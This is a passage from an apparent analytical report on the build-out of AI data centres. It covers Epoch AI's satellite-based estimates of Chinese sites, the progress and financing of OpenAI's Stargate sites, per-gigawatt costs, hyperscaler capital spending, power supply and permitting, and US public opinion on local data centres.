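
Epoch AI counts only two of the campus's three zones, because the third lacks the cooling that AI servers need. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) concludes that three buildings were running by August 2026, based on parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and coloured streaks left by spinning fans. The streaks appear because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI reduced the buildings' capacity to allow for a reported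 rack occupancy of about 76% in the surrounding district.

Horinger had an estimated 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts. That was 18% of Colossus 2's power at the time, and Horinger's chips, mostly Huawei's Ascend 910C, provided about 40% as much compute per megawatt, so it had about 7% of Colossus 2's compute. Counting Colossus 2's November expansion, that share would be 5.5%. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, still less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

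The estimate of Horinger's power is more reliable than the estimate of its compute. On the day Epoch AI published the study, it cut its compute estimate for another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100e to 53,000, but changed the power estimate by only 1%. It cut the compute estimate because it now guessed that the chips there included older Ascends and NVIDIA's H20.

The database also includes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, at another campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100e there, possibly for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. There may be even larger Chinese sites that nobody has identified. *The Build-out*, by the mapping project Globaia, notes that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September data were Chinese, which reflects what open sources can verify. Comparing single sites therefore cannot show how much compute China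 has in total.

### Hidden chips, users and sites

Satellites cannot photograph the chips inside a finished building. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute because the type, number and power use of the chips are all hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show the chips but defends their use for checking construction and making broad estimates. For Colossus 1, estimates based on cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

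Images work best for counting things outdoors. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where the company had permission for 15. The company removed some after public complaints. Such evidence could help check compliance with an international agreement on AI, but it would show only that a site was running. Moving fans look the same whether the chips are training a new model, answering users' questions or working for a tenant. For this reason, Epoch AI labels many of the owners and users it lists as likely or speculative.

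A ranking of sites can also miss how companies use them together. Epoch AI generally counts buildings within 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, spans three states and had a million Trainium2 chips running Anthropic's models in October 2025. That was twice the number in Indiana.

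The largest gap in Epoch AI's database is small sites. Epoch AI looks mainly for sites of 100 megawatts or more, and a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside to identify it in satellite images. By the end of November 2026, the database had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, but by Epoch AI's central estimate, more than half of the world's AI compute was outside those sites.

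## Stargate from announcement to operation

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced Stargate on 21 January 2025 as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists the initial shareholders as the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, according to Wooden's *Tech heavyweights to invest $500 billion in new US AI mega-project* (2025).

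By October 2025, Reuters described Stargate as a project of up to $500 billion and 10 gigawatts. The sites' capacities are hard to add up because, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) points out, companies have reported IT power for some sites and total facility power for others. Much of what OpenAI calls Stargate also seems to lie outside the company it announced in January 2025.

### Who owns the buildings and the chips

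In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts in addition to Abilene. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* noted that they were apparently doing this outside the joint venture, without SoftBank, though OpenAI still called the new locations Stargate sites.

At these sites, a developer builds the campus, and Oracle rents it, installs its own chips, and sells the computing to OpenAI. In New Mexico, for example, STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing the campus, and Oracle will lease it for 18 years with OpenAI as the final customer, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks data centres and power plants. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* put OpenAI's pledged payments to Oracle at $300 billion.

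SoftBank has two sites, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, where it is due to own the hardware. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, probably owns the chips at the site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI is the user at all eight sites but owns none of the chips.

### The eight sites

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates.

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned total power (GW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Operating IT power (MW) | Expected completion |
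|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 | 824 | 618 confirmed, 824 estimated | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 | 1,400 | 0 | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK, BorderPlex | Oracle | 2.2 | 1,750 | 0 | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 | 988 | 0 | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 | 902 | 0 | End of 2028 |
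| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 | 857 | 0 | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank, Foxconn | SoftBank | under 0.3 | 214 | 0 | March 2027 |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | G42 | G42 (likely) | about 1.4 | 1,000 | 0 confirmed | January 2028 |

The IT power figures for Michigan, Wisconsin, Milam and Lordstown match the total power divided by 1.4, so they are no more certain than the totals. The UAE total was calculated by multiplying its IT power figure by 1.4.

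Crusoe began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024. Oracle (2025) wrote in a September 2025 fact sheet that one building was running and the other seven should be complete by mid-2026. Six of the eight were ready by September 2026, and Epoch AI's count of the last two is an estimate.

Epoch AI has previously counted buildings at Abilene as operational before they were. In its April 2026 report, it estimated that four were operating, with 0.6 gigawatts of total power. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which meant two buildings, and Epoch AI now dates the next two to late May. That date may also be too early, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a Crusoe press release as showing that they were still not online in June. A building can look finished from above for months before its chips are working, so the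 estimate for the last two buildings needs some caution.

At Shackelford, 20 kilometres away, Vantage is constructing ten buildings. Oracle expected delivery of the first in the second half of 2026, but state filings now give 15 February 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing equipment, which puts the start of operation in August 2027. Tom's Hardware cited Shackelford as an example of possible delays that the analytics company SynMax had found in satellite images. But it gave late 2026 as the delivery date for the entire campus, when Oracle had promised only the first building by then. That building is a few months late. Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter that Texas did not grant a permit for enough gas engines to power the full campus until 19 November 2026.

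The expected delivery date for the New Mexico site has slipped much further. In September 2025, Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* put it in 2026. Satellite images from June 2026 show structural work but no finished roofs. A stormwater permit points to the end of 2027, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year to that date because of the state of the site.

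In Michigan, Related Digital began clearing land in December 2025 and had started groundwork for the first of three buildings by March. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* bases its completion date on when the local utility, DTE, is due to supply full power, which is December 2027 but may be a year later. Vantage's site in Wisconsin started a month after the Michigan site and looks further along. By late July, two of its four buildings were about half roofed, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. Construction Dive put the price of the Wisconsin campus at $15 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $34 billion including chips, so announced prices for different sites are not always comparable.

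SoftBank's two Stargate sites, Lordstown and Milam, were supposed to be built faster than the others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* reported in September 2025 that they would provide 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, or by March 2027. Lordstown is mainly a factory for servers and other data-centre equipment, in a former General Motors plant, and its data centre will provide at most 0.3 gigawatts. The roof was mostly in place by the end of July 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* still uses the companies' target date. Milam should provide the other 1.2 gigawatts, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* puts its expected completion 21 months later than promised. SB Energy, SoftBank's data-centre and energy subsidiary, was putting up the steel frame of the first building there in March 2026.

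Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates December 2026 for the first 200 megawatts. This is one of its weaker estimates, because the latest detailed image is more than a year old and shows two partly built buildings. Epoch AI compared them with Khazna's building in Ajman, which is over a year late. The site also depends on American permission to export the chips.

### Why Microsoft took the Abilene expansion

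Oracle's 2025 fact sheet also mentioned a possible 600-megawatt expansion near the Abilene campus. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that the two companies had dropped the expansion after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. The Decoder reported that the extra power was at least a year away, and that OpenAI wanted to put NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips in a different data centre rather than add more Blackwells at Abilene. The Blackwell plan had become less attractive because those chips would no longer have been the newest by the time they were switched on.

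Oracle called the reports about Abilene "false and incorrect" and said it had completed the leasing for its 4.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this did not address whether the expansion had been dropped. On 27 March O'Brien (2026) reported that Microsoft was taking over the project after OpenAI declined to pursue it. Meta had also considered leasing the site, and NVIDIA had helped arrange the talks.

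Microsoft's version of the Abilene expansion has two buildings and an on-site power plant, with 900 megawatts in all. w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026) reported that site preparation had begun and that the first building should be online by mid-2027. The site probably appealed to Microsoft because it could build faster without having to find land and a developer first. In *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, Epoch AI expects the site to be finished in late 2027, with 672 megawatts of IT power.

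In September 2025, Fortune (2025) put Stargate's announced pipeline at nearly 7 gigawatts, which matches the 5.5 gigawatts in Oracle's fact sheet plus SoftBank's 1.5. Oracle's figure included a 600-megawatt expansion that OpenAI later gave up. That expansion will probably still be built, but for a different company.

### Chip agreements and spending targets

OpenAI also made agreements with chip designers that involved even larger figures. In September 2025 NVIDIA signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying part of it for each gigawatt of NVIDIA systems that OpenAI deployed, up to 10 gigawatts. The letter left the final terms open. In February 2026 NVIDIA put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round, far less than the $100 billion maximum in the letter.

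AMD agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026. It also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if the companies met certain targets, including some for AMD's share price. A week later Broadcom agreed to develop and supply 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's custom chip was going into production by the autumn of 2026, but 10 gigawatts of working systems were still a long way off.

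The three agreements total 26 gigawatts. They cover chips that have to be housed in data centres, so adding them to the capacity of the sites would count the same gigawatts twice. Epoch AI lists only NVIDIA chips at Abilene and Shackelford, the two American sites where it names the hardware.

The dollar totals are just as easy to misread. Fortune described more than $400 billion of investment "over the next three years", while TechRepublic reported the same sum as money already put towards Stargate and included projects with the cloud company CoreWeave. A month later, the new Michigan site raised the plan to more than 8 gigawatts and $450 billion, according to Techzine's *OpenAI and Oracle aim for 1 gigawatt+ Stargate data center*. Epoch AI's cost estimates for the seven American sites in the table total about $263 billion.

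OpenAI's company-wide targets have changed too. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The second figure covers a shorter period, so the cut is smaller than the difference between the two figures.

### The Ohio lease

On 17 August 2026 OpenAI announced a 20-year lease on another Ohio campus, at a former uranium processing plant. SB Energy will own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will lease it directly rather than through Oracle. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the site will have at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. This figure refers to electricity supply, and the capacity available to the chips will be lower. The first 800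 megawatts of computing are due in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032.

NVIDIA is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of the campus. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and nobody else wants it, including up to $105 billion of lost value if SB Energy has to sell the site. It is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. NVIDIA has a strong interest in the campus because it is due to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips. The guarantee suggests that OpenAI's promise to pay rent for 20 years was not enough on its own to finance the project. If OpenAI ran short of money, NVIDIA could lose a major customer and have to compensate SB Energy at the same time.

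### Announced, contracted, under construction and operating

The table adds up Stargate's capacity in December 2026, including the Ohio lease. It uses total facility power where available and otherwise multiplies IT power by a PUE of 1.4.

| Stage | Gigawatts | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | about 21 | Eight sites (11) and the leased Ohio campus (10) |
| Contracted | about 16 | Abilene (1.2), the Oracle agreement (4.5) and the Ohio lease (10) |
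| Under construction | about 10 | Full planned size of the seven unfinished sites in the first table |
| Operating | 0.9 to 1.2 | Six or eight buildings at Abilene |

These categories overlap, so adding the rows would count some capacity twice. Operating capacity is 4 to 6% of what the companies have announced and roughly a tenth of the original 10 gigawatts.

The contracted total is the least certain. Oracle's four sites outside Abilene would draw 6.9 gigawatts at full size, more than the 4.5 in the agreement. Their combined IT power is about 5 gigawatts, so the agreement may refer to IT power, or it may not cover every building. The total also leaves out the UAE and SoftBank's two earlier sites, which would add up to 2.9 gigawatts if OpenAI has firm contracts for them. Almost two-thirds of the total comes from the Ohio lease, and the power plant for that site has yet to be built.

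"Under construction" is also a generous measure, because it counts a campus at full size once work has started anywhere on it. A stricter count includes only buildings with visible walls, frames or roofs. In the latest images that Epoch AI describes, these include three buildings at Shackelford, two in Wisconsin, two in the UAE and the one at Lordstown. If Wisconsin's four buildings are equal in size, that makes about 1.3 gigawatts of IT power. Milam's first building, the work in New Mexico and anything built since the images were taken would add to this total. Some of the images are many months old.

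### Delays and the record at Abilene

Stargate has missed dates at most of the sites where construction is well advanced. At Abilene, Crusoe planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026 and missed that date by at least two months. Cleanview cites a report by The Information that the campus went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, each about a quarter of the capacity of one Abilene building, because their gigawatt projects were behind schedule.

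Cleanview compares Abilene with Amazon's New Carlisle site, which began around the same time and had five times as much power by March 2026. Comparing power exaggerates OpenAI's disadvantage, because Amazon's chips do less arithmetic per watt. Based on Epoch AI's figures, New Carlisle then had about 2.7 times as much compute as Abilene, which has since overtaken it.

The reply to the critics is the Abilene campus, which Crusoe took from bare ground to a confirmed 618 megawatts of IT power in 27 months, having never built a large data centre before. According to Cleanview, the first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, faster than any others it has measured. The pace of the campus as a whole was less exceptional. Epoch AI finds that large sites typically take 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to one gigawatt of power, and Abilene took about 2.4 years if its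 last two buildings opened in November.

Stargate's dependence on one tenant is a more serious weakness than a few months' delay. Every site in the programme is meant for OpenAI, so a fall in OpenAI's revenue would affect them all at once. Microsoft's arrival at Abilene shows that a developer can replace OpenAI within weeks, but that was one project during a severe shortage of compute. Finding new tenants for several gigawatts after a fall in demand would be much harder. Oracle has the money to continue for now. It said in November 2026 that it had secured all the funding for its current round of investment, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

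If the five other large American sites in the first table match Abilene's pace, each will reach its first gigawatt of total power between January and June 2028. The first of them, Shackelford, has had its land cleared since August 2025 and now has a permit for its power plant.

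## Money, electricity and local consent as limits on building

A campus the size of Shackelford costs more than $50 billion, draws up to 2 gigawatts and needs permits from officials who answer to voters. Shortages of chips and memory limit the whole industry, but a company that has its chips still needs money, electricity and permission to run them.

### What one gigawatt costs

Published estimates of the cost of building AI data centres run from about $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, partly because they count power differently. Epoch AI at first gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. It now applies a figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power to sites such as Abilene. Newer chips also cost more. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* counts 3,557 racks at about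 $9.1 million each, or $32 billion excluding the building.

Chips become obsolete long before buildings do, so a yearly cost gives a fairer comparison. The standard way to spread a purchase over its life is:

yearly cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the annual cost of capital and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. In its model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI arrives at 24% of the price per year for servers and networking, and 13% for the building. For electricity, it assumes an average price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and 71% use of capacity:

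1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

The table applies these rates to the $38 billion.

| Part | Purchase price | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $26 billion | $6.2 billion | 74% |
| Land, building and utilities | $12 billion | $1.6 billion | 19% |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.4 billion | 100% |

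Epoch AI's own total for the site, which also covers maintenance, staff and taxes, is about $8.5 billion a year. It depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful, rising to about $13 billion if they last three years and falling to about $7 billion if they last seven. The price of electricity matters much less. A Bernstein estimate in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts the yearly power bill at $1.3 billion, assuming 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even using that figure would raise Epoch AI's total by less than a tenth.

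### Capital spending and cash flow

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $156 billion on capital expenditures in the first quarter of 2026, up from $141 billion in the previous quarter. If the trend in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) continues, they will spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

The five companies' capital spending is growing faster than the cash their businesses bring in. Epoch AI fitted growth curves to figures from their securities filings for mid-2023 to early 2026. Cash capital spending grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, combined spending would overtake combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was reaching it. On the same trends, Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft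 in the third quarter of 2028. These are simple extrapolations that don't model the extra income new data centres may produce, and starting the cash-flow curve at a different quarter moves the combined date by up to half a year.

Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the 12 months to March 2026, but its free cash flow, the amount left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, The Next Web (2026) reported. Oracle's free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which attributes the figure to securities filings.

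All five companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over its working life, even though the companies pay for it upfront. But they need outside money to keep increasing their spending. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Alphabet raised about $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and NVIDIA sold bonds. Until recently, managers could build whatever they chose, but lenders and new shareholders will now have some influence over the pace.

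The spending is also large enough to affect the whole American economy. Epoch AI puts investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. That figure includes ordinary business computing; Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, attributes about 0.8% of GDP to AI. Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and counted all spending above that trend as AI. If companies have cut their other computer purchases to pay for AI, the estimate is too low.

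### How a chip maker's investment returns as sales

Some of the outside money comes from companies that sell the chips. The arrangement works like this:

NVIDIA buys shares in OpenAI → OpenAI rents computing from a cloud company → the cloud company buys NVIDIA chips → NVIDIA records a sale

NVIDIA put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026. If OpenAI spends all of it on rented computing, and the cloud company spends 60 cents of each dollar on NVIDIA equipment, NVIDIA gets back $18 billion in revenue. At NVIDIA's usual margin of about 75%, the equipment costs $4.5 billion to produce, so NVIDIA has in effect paid $16.5 billion for $30 billion of shares. The customer gets real chips, but NVIDIA's sales look stronger than they would if every buyer used its own money.

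This loop is too small to explain NVIDIA's growth. Even if the $18 billion arrived within a year, it would be 4% of annual revenue at the company's latest quarterly rate. Guarantees are a larger risk, because they can cost a supplier the most when its customer stops buying. NVIDIA's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus covers up to $105 billion of lost value, more than three times its investment in OpenAI.

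### Is there enough money?

Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares the build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to buy a company and count on its future earnings to repay the debt. The plan fails if those earnings come too late or interest rates rise. Dubach cites a calculation by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of annual revenue to justify its infrastructure, compared with actual AI revenue of roughly $50–100 billion. Dubach also warns that if the cost of running models keeps falling, today's chips could lose their value before their owners have paid for them.

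Dubach's revenue figures date from early 2026 and are already far too low. Anthropic alone had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year. Older chips have not lost their value so far either, since Anthropic is paying a premium to rent the ones at Colossus 1. But spending commitments have grown along with revenue. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing in November disclosed about $895 billion of them, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing fast to meet its commitments.

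Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, using Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the programme, much of which lenders arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

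About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. A company set up for this one transaction borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss.

| Part of the debt | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
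|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Lenders want 2.75 percentage points more interest on the part without a guarantee. They want some of that extra interest because this part is repaid last, so the guarantee is worth at most $660 million a year on the $24 billion portion it covers. Five developers have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of buildings, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent. That is $10.6 billion of borrowing per gigawatt, which fits Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion well, since developers normally add some of their own money.

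This is good evidence that investors will lend to Anthropic when a richer company shares the risk, but weaker evidence about how far the arrangement can grow. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. On the same terms, 20 gigawatts would need up to $690 billion in loans and about $580 billion in guarantees, which is nearly nine times Broadcom's current annual revenue from AI chips. Broadcom's exposure to each deal falls as the customer pays, but lenders would still have to take on much more of the risk or find other guarantors.

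The Information argues the opposite, that capital is already the main bottleneck. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a McKinsey projection that meeting demand would require nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030. It draws on executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, specialist cloud companies that have no advertising or software business to pay for their chips. Both accounts can be right, because Google can borrow on terms these companies cannot get.

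### Waiting for the grid

Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, but a site without it earns nothing. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, one gigawatt supports about 1.24 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes rates of $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour for Meta's long contracts in 2025. At those rates, the chips would bring in $13–16 billion a year if customers rented all of them. Tripling the price of electricity would add $1.2 billion a year in costs. A developer therefore has good reason to pay for an expensive private power plant if the site can then open even a few months earlier.

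AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI. The strain is greatest near the campuses. SpaceX wants to build one of up to 6 gigawatts in Cochise County, Arizona. Sean (2026) calculates in *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses* that 6 gigawatts equals 19% of the state's generating capacity. SpaceX says it will pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades there.

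Grid operators also have to work out which connection requests are serious. Cleanview's figures imply that American developers have planned about 387 gigawatts of data centres, nearly seven times the 56.7 gigawatts under construction, and many of the planned projects will probably never be built. In August 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, began auditing its connection queue. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that power companies have endorsed ERCOT's plan to process large requests in batches.

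Many developers plan to build their own power plants rather than wait for a grid connection. In October, Cleanview counted more than 100 gigawatts of power plants that data-centre developers had announced for their own use. Amazon's campus in Pecos County, Texas, will start without a grid connection, using a gas plant of up to 7.65 gigawatts. Amazon intends to join the grid when it can, according to Thomas (2026) in *Scoop*. The plant's permit allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, which would make it the largest single source in the United States. *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026) found that a handful of such projects in Texas could together emit more than 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year.

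Large gas turbines are in short supply too, and manufacturers such as Siemens Energy and GE Vernova are expanding production. Some developers use smaller machines in the meantime. SpaceX plans to use 35 mobile turbines at its campus near Brownsville, Texas, and later replace them with eight permanent ones.

OpenAI's Shackelford campus will rely on gas engines for power. Thomas reported on 20 November that a permit issued by Texas the day before allows the energy company VoltaGrid to install 620 engines of about 4.2 megawatts each, totalling 2,582 megawatts. That is nearly 30% more than the campus should draw at its peak, and a site that does not rely on the grid needs such a margin to cover engines that are broken or being serviced. VoltaGrid's earlier permit, for 210 engines and 709 megawatts, covered less than half of what the campus needs. Vantage nevertheless went ahead with all ten buildings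 at once, although tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing depended on a permit that had not yet been issued.

Data centres in Texas now have permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power, almost a third of the capacity of all the gas plants operating in the state. But just before the latest approvals, only about 3 gigawatts was running or under construction, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. The rest was waiting for a developer or a customer to commit.

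### What Americans say about data centres

From 2 to 18 March 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published in May, reports that 71% were opposed and 27% were in favour. 48% of respondents were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. In a follow-up survey, half of the opponents mentioned data centres' use of resources, especially water and energy. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs. Strong opposition was more common among Democrats (56%) than Republicans (39%), but a majority in both parties was opposed.

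Gallup offered no middle answer, so its headline figure of 70% opposed to a local data centre includes many people with no firm view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center let people say that they neither supported nor opposed one, and in the spring it found only 49% opposed. The Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that this had risen to 61% by the next survey, when a quarter of people chose the middle answer. Both organisations found that opponents greatly outnumber supporters.

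Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults in January and 10,548 between 20 July and 9 August about the effects of data centres rather than their construction. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), published in September, compares the results.

| Data centres are "mostly bad" for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 |
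| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax income | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Opinion moved against data centres on every question in about six months. It moved most on quality of life, with only 4% saying data centres were mostly good for it. Views on jobs and taxes were much less hostile, so developers may win people over more easily with money for the community than with assurances about noise and water.

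### How many projects has opposition stopped?

So far, public opposition has stopped far less construction than one might expect from the polls. In September, SemiAnalysis estimated that about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity was in places with local restrictions, but that only 1.5 gigawatts faced delay. Most of the projects already had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until after the restriction expired (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, 2026).

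Opponents have also won partial victories. In June the power company NRG withdrew its application for a gas plant in Hood County, Texas, after local protests, but the related data-centre project remained active (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *NRG withdraws permit for proposed Tolar gas plant amid community opposition*). In West Virginia, however, regulators rejected a challenge over whether the developer of a 5-gigawatt complex controlled its site. *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia* (Patel, 2026) describes other permitting and grid questions the project raises.

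The November elections gave opponents of data centres much more power. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban them. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and these states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41% of the national total, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counts 12 states, but it includes candidates who were only leading at the time and relies on what they had called for. Most of the candidates want to pause new construction until legislators write stricter rules, rather than ban it permanently, and projects already under construction are less exposed.

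On 21 September, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects. But Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* that two campaign groups had found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks. Cleanview saw no new permits for data-centre gas plants for almost two months. Both findings can be true, because data centres need permits for more than gas plants.

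Abbott then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a longer pause, and the regulator began approving gas plants again on 16 November. Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) criticises the regulator for resuming approvals without telling the public. Within a week it had approved about 5 gigawatts, including the plant at Shackelford. Cleanview expects approvals for another 4 to 8 gigawatts before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. She has acknowledged she cannot stop data centres that already have permits. In the short run, the prospect of a stricter governor has given developers and officials a reason to hurry.

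A pause would mostly affect capacity due in 2028, because about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects in its top 20 states in 2027 is already under construction. It forecasts 62.2 gigawatts for the whole country in 2028, most of it not yet started and close to 30% of it in Texas. If Hinojosa withholds approvals until new laws take effect in late summer, developers who still need permits could lose more than half a year. She will have to negotiate those laws with Republicans, who control the Texas Senate.

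### Which limit binds now

The richest companies are short of sites with electricity. Alphabet and Microsoft can still raise money, and customers want more computing than anyone can supply. In June, Epoch AI's newsletter estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Anthropic and OpenAI have been looking for sites as small as 20 megawatts because their large ones are late. Across the industry, chips and memory still limit how much computing capacity gets built. A late power plant can therefore leave one developer short while the chips go to another whose building is ready.

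Money is the tighter limit for Oracle, which already spends more than its business brings in, and for specialist cloud companies that need a guarantor to borrow cheaply. SoftBank's energy subsidiary needed NVIDIA's backing for the Ohio campus. Local consent matters most to developers who want to open sites in 2028 but do not yet have permits.

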